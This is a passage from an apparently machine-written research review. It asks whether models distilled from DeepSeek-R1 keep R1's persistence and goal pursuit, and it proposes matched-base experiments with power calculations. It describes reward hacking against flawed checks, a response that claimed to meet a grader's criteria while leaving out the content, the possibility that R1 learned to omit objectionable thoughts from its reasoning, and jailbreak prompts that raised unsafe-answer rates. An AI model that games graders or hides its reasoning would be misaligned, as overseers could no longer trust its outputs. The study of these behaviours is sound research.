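| MATH-500, jump | 0.777 | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.879 |
| Game of 24, tree | 0.354 | 0.426 | 0.294 | 0.435 |
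| Game of 24, jump | 0.852 | 0.905 | 0.834 | 0.893 |

In seven of the eight comparisons, the student was closer to R1 than to its base model. The exception was the 32B student's tree similarity on MATH-500. The 14B student was closer to R1 on that measure, but by too small a margin to mean much. Distillation seems to have changed how the students move between steps more consistently than how they break a problem down.

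Even the jump similarities may reflect style more than purpose. Before distillation, Qwen2.5-14B already had a jump similarity of 0.873 to R1 on the Game of 24. Zeng and colleagues also put one to three of R1's traces in the prompts of two models without training them. With more traces, the models' pattern of calculating, checking and backtracking on MATH-500 became steadily more like R1's, but their accuracy didn't consistently improve.

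The extraction rules add to this concern because they count a check if the text indicates that the model is verifying a result, even when the model doesn't redo any earlier step. They could therefore count a check for a student that had learned to write "let me verify" without verifying anything.

The six metrics are more informative about persistence. Both students explored, checked, overthought and forgot more than their base models did, and came close to R1. Their success rate per attempt was often lower than their base models', but they solved more Game of 24 puzzles because they made more attempts, and more varied ones. For example, suppose a base model makes two independent attempts at each puzzle, each with a 20% chance of success. It would find a solution to 36% of puzzles. A student that makes eight independent attempts at 15% each would find a solution to 73%.

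R1 differs from DeepSeek-V3 in the same way. The two models share a base and had similar success rates per attempt on this puzzle, but R1 solved more puzzles by trying more solutions. R1's students therefore seem to have picked up much of its tendency to keep trying from text. This is the best available evidence that distillation passes on something like persistence.

However, making many attempts is useful only on tasks that need it. On MATH-500, where most problems have only one or two valid routes to a solution, the students' extra exploration came with a lower success rate, and Zeng and colleagues note that a student may do worse than its base model there. A goal-directed model would explore less when exploring doesn't help. R1 might have the same fault, since DeepSeek acknowledges that R1 reasons too long about simple questions.

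The decoding method may also have made the students look worse. By default, Zeng and colleagues had each model always choose its most probable next token. DeepSeek found that this makes long-reasoning models repeat themselves more, so it sampled with some randomness in its own tests. Repetition could raise the forgetting and overthinking rates. Zeng and colleagues found that randomness had no consistent effect on R1, but didn't repeat the check on the students, which are smaller and may be more prone to repetition.

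### A reinforcement-learned model of the same size

Zeng and colleagues also compared R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with QwQ-32B, an RL-trained reasoning model from Alibaba. Both have 32 billion parameters, and the researchers compared each with the same base, Qwen2.5-32B, so this pair avoids the largest differences between R1 and its students.

QwQ-32B, the RL-trained model, explored and checked more than the student, but the student had a higher success rate on MATH-500. If exploring and checking count as persistence, QwQ-32B was more persistent. However, it also overthought more, continuing more often after it had found a correct answer, which does not help solve the problem. The difference could come from greater determination to solve the problem or from a weaker tendency to stop.

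The researchers call the comparison preliminary because the two models may differ greatly in training data and length of training. Less exploration also doesn't imply a weaker pursuit of the answer. xAI's Grok 3 Mini Beta was about as accurate as R1 but explored less and reached correct solutions more efficiently.

Another of their experiments suggests that RL adapts exploration to the task. They used a variant of GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B on the Game of 24 and Qwen3-8B on mathematics. Jump distance rose on the puzzle and fell on mathematics, while the success rate rose on both. R1's students, by contrast, explored more than their base models on both tests. This fits the idea that distilled models copy their teacher's habits whether or not those habits suit the task, though RL on a single task is much narrower than R1's training. Alibaba had also distilled both Qwen3 models, so the experiment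 shows that a distilled model can learn to adapt its exploration through RL.

### Studies that test the students in R1's place

Some researchers use the students as substitutes for R1. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) aims to characterize how R1 thinks, but it analyzes the 14B Qwen and 8B Llama students. Such results apply to R1 only if distillation preserves the mechanism under study. Because this kind of work assumes that it does, it can't be evidence that the students and R1 are alike.

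Yamaguchi and colleagues found that two students were very similar. They took opening sentences from R1-Distill-Llama-8B's reasoning about harmful requests, had the model continue from each sentence 15 times, and scored the answers from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance. For a request about identity theft, the average score was 0.00 when the reasoning began by noting that someone was asking how to commit it, and 0.98 when it began with the model trying to figure out how someone might commit it.

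The same sentences had similar effects on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with scores of 0.13 and 1.00. The two students have different base models, so they may have learned the association from the traces. The match wasn't exact, since a third opening gave 0.18 in one student and 0.58 in the other. Yamaguchi and colleagues did not test R1, so it isn't clear whether R1 has the same association or both students acquired it because they lacked R1's safety training.

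The finding makes it harder to separate the style of reasoning from its purpose, because a small difference in wording decided what these students did. On 32 requests where the outcome depended on the reasoning, the 8B student's decision was often settled after its first sentence. The RL-trained GPT-OSS-20B settled on its decision more gradually, but OpenAI had also trained that model to reason about safety policies, so RL may not be the cause of the difference.

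DeepSeek has published counts of the thinking tokens R1 used on problems from 2024 mathematics contests, a measurement that would be easy to repeat on a student. R1 used fewer than 7,000 tokens on simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. A student that stopped at 7,000 tokens on hard problems might be giving up early. The comparison would need to use problems that are equally difficult for each model, because a problem that is simple for R1 may be hard for a student.

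### Differences in size

If someone did test R1 and a student on goal pursuit, the first difficulty would be that the student is smaller. On raw scores, its mistakes would make it look less goal-directed and less persistent than it is, and they could bias its exploit rate in either direction.

Small size can also make a model look less goal-directed. In DeepSeek's early RL runs, 7B and 16B models began to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer. These models had learned from rewards, so imitation can't explain the repetition. Similar repetition in a 7B student would therefore be weak evidence that distillation made it less goal-directed.

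It is unclear whether to match models by total or active parameters. R1 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, which is closer to the 32B student than to the 70B one, but it can still draw on far more stored knowledge than either.

Comparing the students with each other could help to estimate the effect of size, since they all learned from the same data. If the gap in persistence from R1 were smaller for the 32B student than for the 14B one, size would be a likely cause. That pair and the 1.5B and 7B pair are the only ones whose bases come from the same series and had the same kind of pretraining. A difference between the 7B and 14B students could also come from the extra mathematical training of the 7B student's base.

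### When a test is too hard for the student

In extreme cases, a model is too unskilled at a task for its goal-directedness to be measured. For their study of deception in groups of agents, *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) needed a language model that could play chess. They tried eight model configurations, including R1-Distill-Llama-70B but not R1.

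Each model played 20 games against the chess program Stockfish. On each turn, the model received the position and two to four candidate moves, and chose one. After the opening and up to 20 of the model's moves, Stockfish evaluated the position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The researchers capped the evaluation at 1,000 in either direction, so −1,000 means the model was at least ten pawns behind or had lost.

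| Player | Stockfish's strength (Elo rating) | Median result | Mean result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random moves | 1320 | −1,000 | −984.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 1320 | −1,000 | −963.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1320 | −989.5 | −819.5 |
| Grok, reasoning version | 1320 | +30 | +84.2 |
| Grok, reasoning version | 2200 | −468.5 | −437.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2200 | 0 | −7.8 |

R1's largest student did about as well as a program that picked moves at random. Its mean was a fifth of a pawn higher, a negligible difference over 20 games. This is a floor effect, meaning the test can't distinguish among players below a certain level.

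The result doesn't show whether the student tried to win. A model that analyzed every move carefully but misjudged the positions would score −1,000, and so would one that chose the first move on the list. The capability-conditioned score would be meaningless because its ceiling would be almost equal to the random return. An exploit rate from such games would be just as hard to interpret, since a model that can't follow the game may also miss the chance to cheat.

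An easier version might make the test useful. The opponent's strength matters a lot, because Grok was roughly level with the weaker Stockfish and far behind the stronger one. Le Mercier and colleagues also measured the quality of individual moves in their main experiments. Measuring the student's moves in the same way might reveal some skill that the final position doesn't show, because a few terrible moves can lose a game in which the others were reasonable.

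Easy tests show little about which models would persist when a problem becomes difficult, because many of the scores are already close to the maximum. On MATH-500, R1 scores 97.3% and four of its students score between 92% and 95%.

### Different base models

Differences between base models are harder to correct for, because their direction is unpredictable. On some tests, the choice of base can matter more than a doubling of the parameter count. For example, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B does better than the 70B Llama student on single AIME answers and on Codeforces.

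The base model may matter even more for propensities. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, the same training led Qwen2.5-7B to hack in nearly every response and Llama-3.1-8B hardly at all. If R1 cheated more than a Llama student, the student's base model could be the whole explanation, and a Qwen student might cheat more than R1.

The models were also pretrained on different text. *DeepSeek-R1* states that DeepSeek-V3-Base's training data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek didn't seek them out. Such pages might teach a base model how assistants reason and how people test them. When DeepSeek wanted a base model that had certainly not been trained on traces from reasoning models, it used Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before OpenAI released the first reasoning model, but it used the later Qwen2.5 series for the students. Some of a student's self-checking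 or awareness of tests might therefore come from its pretraining, which would make distillation look more effective than it was.

### Weak tool use

A student may fail at agent tasks because it can't operate the tools. *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?* (2025) reports that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B made 1% progress on a planning benchmark, while Qwen2.5-7B made 33% and a compressed model with only 3 billion parameters made 23%. The paper attributes the low score to R1's lack of training in tool use and to the limited capacity of a small model, which may lose practical skills as it gains mathematical ones.

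The drop can't all be due to distillation, though. The student's base was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, not Qwen2.5-7B, so the two models already differed before DeepSeek trained the student. The additional mathematical training may have weakened its tool use. The benchmark results don't include R1, so they don't show a gap between teacher and student.

DeepSeek acknowledges that R1 can't use tools such as search engines and calculators and that it produces structured output less well than other models. R1 also received little RL on software engineering tasks because they take a long time to evaluate. A student that imitated only R1's written reasoning had little chance to learn these skills.

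*Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools* (2025) suggests that students' weak performance on agent tasks may be due in large part to what their teachers demonstrated, rather than to a limit of imitation. Students that imitated an agent searching for information and running code did better than students that imitated only reasoning text, and roughly matched or beat text-only students two to four times their size.

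A model that uses tools poorly will complete fewer exploits as well as fewer tasks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that R1 and a student would both exploit a flawed check in 15% of the runs in which their commands work. If R1's commands work in 80% of runs and the student's in 20%, the measured exploit rates will be 12% and 3%. The student will look more honest than R1, and its lower task score will make it look less persistent, even if the two models are equally honest and persistent. Researchers should report how often each model's commands work, and calculate a second exploit rate from only the runs in which they do.

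### Preference training in the largest student

The 70B student is the closest to R1 in size, but its behavior may come from Meta's training as much as from DeepSeek's traces. DeepSeek made it from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained on human preferences. It is the only one of the six students that started as a finished assistant.

This could make the 70B student follow instructions more faithfully and cheat less than a student that had only imitated R1's teacher. It might also recognize tests better, since Nayan and colleagues found that instruction tuning improves detection. These effects could make a comparison of R1 with this student misleading about distillation in general. DeepSeek also fine-tuned it at the lowest initial learning rate of the six students, a fifth of the rate for the 1.5B student. A lower rate changes the model less at each step, so more of Meta's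 training may have survived, though larger models usually need lower rates anyway.

### What R1's final round of RL changed

R1 had preference training too, in a final RL stage that its students skipped. Because DeepSeek tested the checkpoint from just before this stage, Dev3, we can see what the stage changed:

| Test | What it measures | Dev3 | R1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | How often a judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's (%) | 62.1 | 87.6 |
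| ArenaHard | The same kind of judgment on harder requests (%) | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| IFEval | Obedience to explicit instructions (%) | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Code editing in several languages (%) | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing problems in real software (%) | 45.6 | 49.2 |
| Codeforces | Contest programming (rating) | 1746 | 2029 |
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions (%) | 71.2 | 71.5 |
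| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics (%) | 78.1 | 79.8 |

The largest percentage gains were in how much judges liked the answers. The gain on AIME was about half a problem out of 30. DeepSeek calls the improvements in mathematics and code marginal, which fits AIME but hardly fits Codeforces, where the rating rose by 283 points.

The stage had 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used general requests and preference rewards only in the last 400. It kept that part short because longer training on learned rewards could lead to reward hacking. The gains in answer quality probably came mostly from these 400 steps, but DeepSeek doesn't report scores from just before them.

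This stage could bias a comparison in several ways. Obeying instructions better would make R1 less likely to skip required steps, which some benchmarks count as an exploit. Training on a learned helpfulness reward might make R1 more likely to use exploits, by teaching it to satisfy a judge. If R1 stayed with an assigned task longer than a student did, that could be because it follows instructions better, rather than because RL on correct answers made it more goal-directed.

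The safety reward might make R1 look better behaved than its students, but the effect may be modest. On DeepSeek's set of 1,120 harmful or sensitive questions, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2%, compared with 17.6% for DeepSeek-V3. When DeepSeek added prompts designed to defeat the models' safeguards, R1's rate rose to 85.9% and V3's to 36.4%. DeepSeek doesn't report these tests for the students.

Comparisons of the models' written reasoning may have a less obvious bias. DeepSeek's helpfulness reward considered only the final answer, but its harmlessness reward also covered the reasoning. R1 may therefore have learned to leave objectionable thoughts out of its reasoning without acting differently. The students copied traces generated before DeepSeek applied this reward, so it didn't shape their reasoning. If researchers counted how often each model wrote about cheating or being tested, R1 could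 seem less inclined to cheat, or less aware of being tested, than a student with the same tendencies.

### R1 is also largely an imitator

Even without all these differences, comparing R1 with its students would not compare RL with imitation, because they all imitated Dev2, the checkpoint from the first RL stage. DeepSeek trained Dev3 on the same 800,000 samples as the students, then gave it one more round of RL to produce R1.

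If R1 were more persistent than every student, we couldn't tell from the comparison whether the cause was its final RL stage or its much larger base model. If R1 and the students were equally persistent, that wouldn't show that imitation preserves everything RL creates, because R1 might have lost the same thing as its students when DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained it on text.

Comparing Dev2 with Dev3, which share a base, would show such a loss. Imitation caused almost no loss in mathematics. Dev3 scored higher than Dev2 on AIME (78.1% against 74.0%) and slightly lower on MATH-500 (95.4% against 95.9%). DeepSeek didn't measure either checkpoint's propensities, and its list of released models includes R1, R1-Zero and the six students but not Dev2 or Dev3. Outside researchers therefore can't compare Dev2 with Dev3 or Dev3 with R1, which would be the two most informative comparisons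 within R1's own training.

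## Which comparison would isolate the effect of reinforcement learning?

To isolate the effect of RL, researchers need models that started from the same base and differ only in their later training. Such a matched-base comparison removes two of the largest differences between R1 and its students, size and pretraining. A shared base is not enough by itself, because later training can differ in several ways at once, as it did for DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, and Thaman calls for more controlled comparisons. Several groups have made matched-base comparisons since R1's release. Most measured accuracy, not goal pursuit, but their results show what a better test would have to control for.

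### Reward and imitation on one 32B base

DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B in two ways. Distillation produced R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. RL alone, for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science problems, produced Qwen2.5-32B-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* gives both models' scores:

| Test | Qwen2.5-32B-Zero (%) | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024, single answer | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| AIME 2024, majority vote of 64 | 60.0 | 83.3 |
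| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 |

The student did better on every test. But it was trained on traces from a model with about 20 times as many parameters, which had itself learned through RL, so the result doesn't show that imitation is the better method in general.

The student is the more capable model in this pair, whereas R1 is more capable than its students. If the RL-trained model were more persistent in both comparisons, greater capability couldn't explain the difference. However, DeepSeek's list of released models doesn't include Qwen2.5-32B-Zero, so outside researchers have to use other RL-trained models with the same base.

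Hu, Lu and colleagues used three such models, DAPO-32B, ORZ-32B and SimpleRL-32B, in *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* (2026). All three are "zero-RL" models, meaning their developers applied RL directly to the base model. For comparison, Hu and colleagues made their own student. They had R1 answer all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 once each, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the answers for five epochs.

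| | Distilled | DAPO | ORZ | SimpleRL | Base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training problems | 920 | 17,000 | 57,000 | 8,000 | – |
| AIME 2024 (%) | 61.2 | 50.6 | 41.9 | 27.3 | 16.8 |
| AIME 2025 (%) | 50.0 | 32.9 | 33.3 | 10.2 | 8.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (%) | 60.0 | 48.7 | 57.7 | 48.4 | 34.9 |
| MATH-500 (%) | 93.8 | 68.0 | 90.7 | 89.2 | 70.1 |
| Tokens per answer, AIME 2024 | 13,975 | 7,916 | 10,174 | 1,182 | 1,148 |
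| Tokens per answer, MATH-500 | 4,239 | 5,250 | 4,230 | 662 | 603 |

Training on just 100 traces was enough for the student to beat all three zero-RL models on AIME 2025. The base can hardly have learned much new mathematics from so few examples, so Hu and colleagues looked at how the models reason. The zero-RL models usually chose a method at the start and followed it step by step, as the base did. The student tried an idea, expressed doubt about it and switched to another, which Hu and colleagues call flexible reasoning. It often wrote words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which the zero-RL models almost never used.

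To find out whether the student had learned only the words, the researchers blocked it from writing them. Its AIME 2024 score fell from 61.2% to 50.3%, which is about DAPO-32B's score, and its MATH-500 score fell only from 93.8% to 91.7%. The student had therefore learned more than a way of talking. But the result doesn't refute the theory that imitation teaches only the form of goal pursuit, because that theory also predicts good performance on problems like those in the training data.

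Answer length is more direct evidence of persistence. The student's answers were 3.3 times as long on AIME 2024 as on the easier MATH-500, while the ratios for the zero-RL models ranged from 1.5 to 2.4. Its effort seems to have increased more with difficulty than theirs did, though some of the extra length on hard problems could be repetition.

Hu and colleagues also kept the traces in which R1 got the answer wrong, about 134 of the 920. DeepSeek had removed such traces from its own students' data. Training one student on all 920 traces and another on only the correct ones would show whether DeepSeek's filter affected how long students keep trying.

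### Did the zero-RL models hack their rewards?

*Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same study, says that some zero-RL models seem more prone to reward hacking and overfitting. One sign is that DAPO-32B scored 68.0% on MATH-500, slightly below its base model. Hu and colleagues suggest this may be because DAPO's training accepted only whole-number answers. A model that habitually gives whole-number answers will get a problem wrong if the answer is a fraction.

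That would be overfitting to the format of the reward rather than exploiting a flawed check. The three models also differ greatly. ORZ-32B, which also learned by RL alone, scored 90.7% on the same test. The result therefore raises a question about one training setup but doesn't give an exploit rate for RL.

### New knowledge or better use of old knowledge?

R1's traces may contain facts and methods that the student's base model never learned, whereas RL can only build on what the base model can already do. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, tried to separate these two effects. They distinguish accuracy, the chance that a single answer is right, from capability, which they measure as the share of problems a model solves at least once in 256 attempts. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in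 256 attempts, so this measure detects very rare successes.

RL on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 62.6% to 74.8%, but capability stayed at about 97%. The RL-trained model never solved 17% of the hard problems that the base model had solved one to four times in 256 attempts. Kim and colleagues attribute this to GRPO, which gets no training signal from a group of answers that are all wrong, so easier problems determine the updates.

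R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which has the same base, improved on both measures. On AIME 2025, it solved 70.0% of the problems at least once, while the base solved 56.7%. To test whether new knowledge caused the gains, Kim and colleagues trained their own student on correct answers by Alibaba's QwQ-32B, using only problems that the base had sometimes solved. This student became more accurate, but its advantage over the base disappeared as the number of attempts grew. They conclude that distillation extends capability only when it adds knowledge.

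The conclusion is plausible, but the amount of training could also explain the difference, since the experiment's student was trained on at most 30,000 traces and DeepSeek's on 800,000. Even if the base model can solve the chosen problems, the teacher's solutions may use methods unfamiliar to it.

In a test of persistence, a student of R1 might therefore keep going longer than a zero-RL model simply because it has learned more approaches to try. Training the student on traces from a teacher with the same base model would avoid this problem.

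Kim and colleagues made such a pair for another purpose. They fine-tuned the original Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the RL-trained model's correct answers, and the copy scored 74.2%, against 74.8% for its teacher. Fine-tuning the base model on its own correct answers raised its score only to 63.4%, so the copy's higher score came from something specific to the teacher's answers. Chen, Gao and Wu's logic-puzzle experiment produced a similar pair.

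The teacher and its copy have the same size, the same base model and nearly the same accuracy, but only the teacher was trained with reinforcement learning. Of the pairs described here, this one is the closest to a test of whether imitators are less goal-directed than the models they copy. Kim and colleagues tested the two models only on mathematics. The teacher, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Oat-Zero, is public, and they have released their code, so others could rebuild the copy and test both models for goal-directedness.

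### An audit with matched baselines

In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared the behavior of reasoning models with that of instruction-tuned models of the same kind on six dimensions, including toxicity, stereotyping and privacy. They grouped the reasoning models by training method: SFT on reasoning traces, RL, and distillation from a stronger model.

To measure toxicity, an automatic tool scored every model's responses to the same 1,200 prompts under different system prompts. The table gives each group's average score, where lower is better.

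| System prompt | Instruction-tuned (%) | SFT (%) | RL (%) | Distilled (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 17.7 | 41.9 | 31.4 | 20.3 |
| Forbids toxic content | 13.5 | 40.9 | 20.9 | 13.8 |

A study of goal-directedness could copy this plan, with a baseline for each model, identical prompts, and several behaviors measured side by side. The audit doesn't measure goal-directedness, because its prompts don't require sustained effort toward a goal and it doesn't estimate how well each model could have done. For example, the SFT group's accuracy on simple ethical judgments fell from 59.1% to 25.7%, while its refusals of these harmless questions rose from 0.5% to 82.7%. These figures show a change in which questions the models answer, but not how much effort they put into tasks they attempt.

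The groups don't cleanly separate RL from imitation, either. The SFT group includes a model from the s1 series, which Hu and colleagues describe as distillation, so both the SFT and distilled groups include models trained by imitation. On neutral prompts, these two groups differ by 21.6 points, about twice the RL group's difference from either. The choice of base model, teacher and data could therefore matter more than whether a model learned from rewards.

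Some of the baselines are also wrong for isolating RL. In one analysis, Kini and colleagues measured how far training had moved two models, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and DeepScaleR, from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, but neither model started there. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and *JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) lists DeepScaleR among the models that other developers made by applying RL to R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The difference between DeepScaleR and an instruction-tuned model therefore includes everything that distillation changed. Comparing DeepScaleR with R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B would isolate the RL.

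### The same student before and after RL

The cleanest released pair of this kind is R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and JustRL. To produce JustRL, He and colleagues trained the distilled model with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems for 4,380 steps, with a right-or-wrong reward and the same settings throughout. They added no new traces and no second teacher, so the two models differ only by one run of RL.

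The average score on nine mathematics tests rose from 37.7% to 54.9%, and on AIME 2024 from 29.9% to 52.6%. The average response during training shrank from over 7,000 tokens to between 4,000 and 5,000. The reward included no explicit penalty for length, but responses were limited to 15,000 tokens, and an answer cut off there would presumably earn nothing. A researcher who measured persistence by counting tokens would conclude that RL had made the student less persistent, even though it was solving many more problems.

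The difference between the two models gives information about what the model learned from RL. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) calculated how much RL had raised or lowered the probability of each token and used that change as a reward for training other models. Training with this reward raised R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 56.7% to 63.1%. Training it to imitate JustRL directly lowered its score to about 50%, because JustRL is the weaker model.

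The same technique could help test propensities. If JustRL exploited flawed checks more often than the student it came from, researchers could pass the change on to R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and see whether its exploit rate rose too. If it did, the effect would be less likely to be a quirk of one small model.

Comparing the pair can show what RL adds to a student, but not what the student failed to learn from its teacher. He and colleagues also report only mathematics scores, so their results don't show whether JustRL is more persistent, more inclined to cheat or better at recognizing tests.

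Other RL-trained versions of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B could be used to repeat the comparison. In April 2025, *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* found that most versions available at the time were not significantly better than the student, with DeepScaleR as the clear exception. Versions that gained little accuracy are useful here because greater skill could hardly explain a difference between their behavior and the student's. But if their behavior didn't differ either, the RL might have been too weak to change anything.

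### Larger models with every stage released

A model with 1.5 billion parameters will probably fail most agent tasks, which would make its goal-directedness impossible to measure. OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B, another distilled model to which He and colleagues applied their method, is no larger. A 7B version of the pair is feasible, because Feng and colleagues ran RL directly on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as a baseline.

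The best larger option is Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe models with 7 and 32 billion parameters in *Olmo 3*, and release the training data and the checkpoints from every stage. The reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, started from the base model and went through SFT on examples with long reasoning traces, then direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor the better of two given responses, and finally RL.

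Comparing the final model with the DPO checkpoint would isolate the effect of RL in this family, whereas comparing it with the SFT checkpoint would mix the effects of DPO and RL. A second test is possible at the 32B size, where Olmo 3.1 Think had more RL than Olmo 3 Think. If RL increases persistence or reward hacking, Olmo 3.1 Think should show more of it.

The institute also applied RL directly to the 7B base model, in separate runs on mathematics, code, instruction following and a general mixture. But the later part of the base model's pretraining had already included reasoning traces, so these runs don't show what RL does without any imitation. With Olmo, at least, researchers can look up which traces the pretraining data included.

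Many other checkpoints are available for models that answer without long reasoning. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, all with separate checkpoints after SFT and after DPO. Testing these would help show whether a result holds for more than one base model.

### Why the test needs four models

A full test would compare the base, a student, the student after RL, and the base after RL. Public models already fill all four places for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B:

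| Model | Training after the base | Public example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base | None | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
| Student | SFT on traces | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
| Student plus RL | SFT on traces, then RL | JustRL |
| RL from the base | RL only | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Oat-Zero |

All four are necessary because RL may affect a student differently from a base model. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-7B learned to hack only when RL followed SFT. Comparing only the student with the RL-only model would have missed this, because neither model hacked.

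The kind of imitation matters too. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) first trained students either by SFT on a teacher's answers or by on-policy distillation, then gave both the same RL. A language model scored their answers to science questions against a list of criteria. After 600 steps, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2% of the responses from the model that began with SFT and 1.7% from the one that began with on-policy distillation. One response claimed to be at least 7,000 words long and to meet the criteria, but left out the content.

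The researchers then had the judge rescore the flagged responses without giving credit for such claims. The first model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the second's fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. The teacher had access to the criteria when it wrote the SFT answers, which may have taught the student to talk about them. On-policy distillation would therefore be a useful fifth condition, between SFT and RL.

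The public models in the table are good enough for a pilot study, but they weren't trained on the same problems, and R1's traces introduced outside knowledge. In a purpose-built experiment, the student should train on traces from the model trained by RL from the base, as in Kim and colleagues' pair. The four models would then include a teacher and its student.

The student that goes through RL also gets more training than the one that doesn't. As a further control, another copy of the student could get the same number of steps of SFT on its own correct answers. If RL changed the student's behavior and this extra SFT did not, the amount of training couldn't be the reason.

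The starting model should have had no RL before the experiment, because earlier RL could add to the effect under study or hide it. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) makes this point about reward hacking and therefore uses two instruction-tuned models from before RL on checkable answers became standard. Hu and colleagues chose a base model rather than Qwen2.5-Instruct for a similar reason.

### Checking that the models are equally capable

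A shared base doesn't make the models equally skilled. JustRL solves far more problems than the student it came from, so a direct comparison on hard tasks would again mix skill with goal pursuit. The experiment could run as follows:

1. Split each task into subtasks and measure every model's success on each one separately.
2. Keep the tasks on which the models being compared have nearly equal success on every subtask, using a limit set in advance.
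3. If too few tasks remain, use an earlier RL checkpoint whose skills are closer to the student's.
4. Give all the models the same full tasks, the same prompts and the same limits on length and time.

The full tasks can come from the tests described earlier: block-building for goal-directedness, collapsing towers and shared histories for persistence, flawed checks for reward hacking, and a mix of tests and real conversations for situational awareness.

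Running the RL with a reliable check would show whether rewarding correct answers makes a model more inclined to cheat elsewhere. If the check were flawed instead, the experiment would show how readily each model learns to cheat, including any tendency to cheat that stayed hidden after imitation.

The comparison also depends on how researchers calculate the exploit rate. For ordinary programming problems, Khalifa and colleagues count hacks as a share of the solutions that pass the visible tests, because a model that fails every test would otherwise look honest. But this measure can make a weak model look worse than a strong one that hacks equally often. If two models each hack in 5 of 100 attempts, but one solves 80 problems honestly and the other solves 20, hacks make up 5.9% of the first model's passing solutions and 20% of the second's. Reporting hacks as a share of all attempts as well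 as of passing solutions would avoid both problems.

### How many runs are enough?

Suppose the true exploit rates are 5% for one model and 10% for another. For a test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of runs per model is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. With p₁ = 0.05 and p₂ = 0.10, the bracket is 0.0475 + 0.09 = 0.1375, and n is (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 runs per model. Rarer exploits require many more runs, about 2,300 per model to distinguish a rate of 1% from 2%.

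These figures are for independent runs. Ten attempts at the same task are not independent, because a model is likely to cheat on every attempt if the task has an obvious loophole. If the correlation between attempts at the same task is 0.2, the number of runs needed grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, to about 1,200 runs spread over 120 tasks. Adding tasks is usually better than repeating the same ones.

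Running the models more times can't make up for training each kind only once. Random choices in training, such as the order of the examples, can change a model's habits, as the wide spread among Dang and colleagues' three student models showed. With one model of each kind, researchers could show that those two models differ, but not that RL generally causes the difference.

The number of trained models needed to support a general claim depends on how much exploit rates vary between random seeds. If the standard deviation were 3 percentage points, detecting an average difference of 5 points with 80% power would take about seven trained models per condition, even if each model were tested an unlimited number of times. The training by He and colleagues took 32 graphics processors about 15 days, so seven repetitions would occupy the same hardware for 15 weeks. Shorter training on fewer problems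 would take less computing time but might change the models too little.

### No significant difference does not mean no difference

A study that finds no significant difference may be too small to detect one. With 100 independent runs per model, a test would miss a real difference between rates of 5% and 10% about 73% of the time. If researchers treated such results as evidence that students are just like their teachers, smaller studies would appear to support that claim more often because they miss more real differences.

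To support a claim that two models are equivalent, researchers should decide before the experiment on the smallest difference that would matter, called the equivalence margin. They then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference and call the models equivalent only if the whole interval lies within the margin. This procedure has at most a 5% chance of declaring two models equivalent when they differ by the margin or more.

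Suppose the equivalence margin is 3 percentage points, and the student exploits the check in 22 of 432 runs (5.1%) and the teacher in 26 of 432 (6.0%). The interval for the difference runs from −1.6 to +3.5 points. The study hasn't found a difference, because the interval includes zero, or shown equivalence, because it extends past 3 points. With the same rates in 1,500 runs each, the interval would shrink to between −0.5 and +2.3 points, and the models would count as equivalent.

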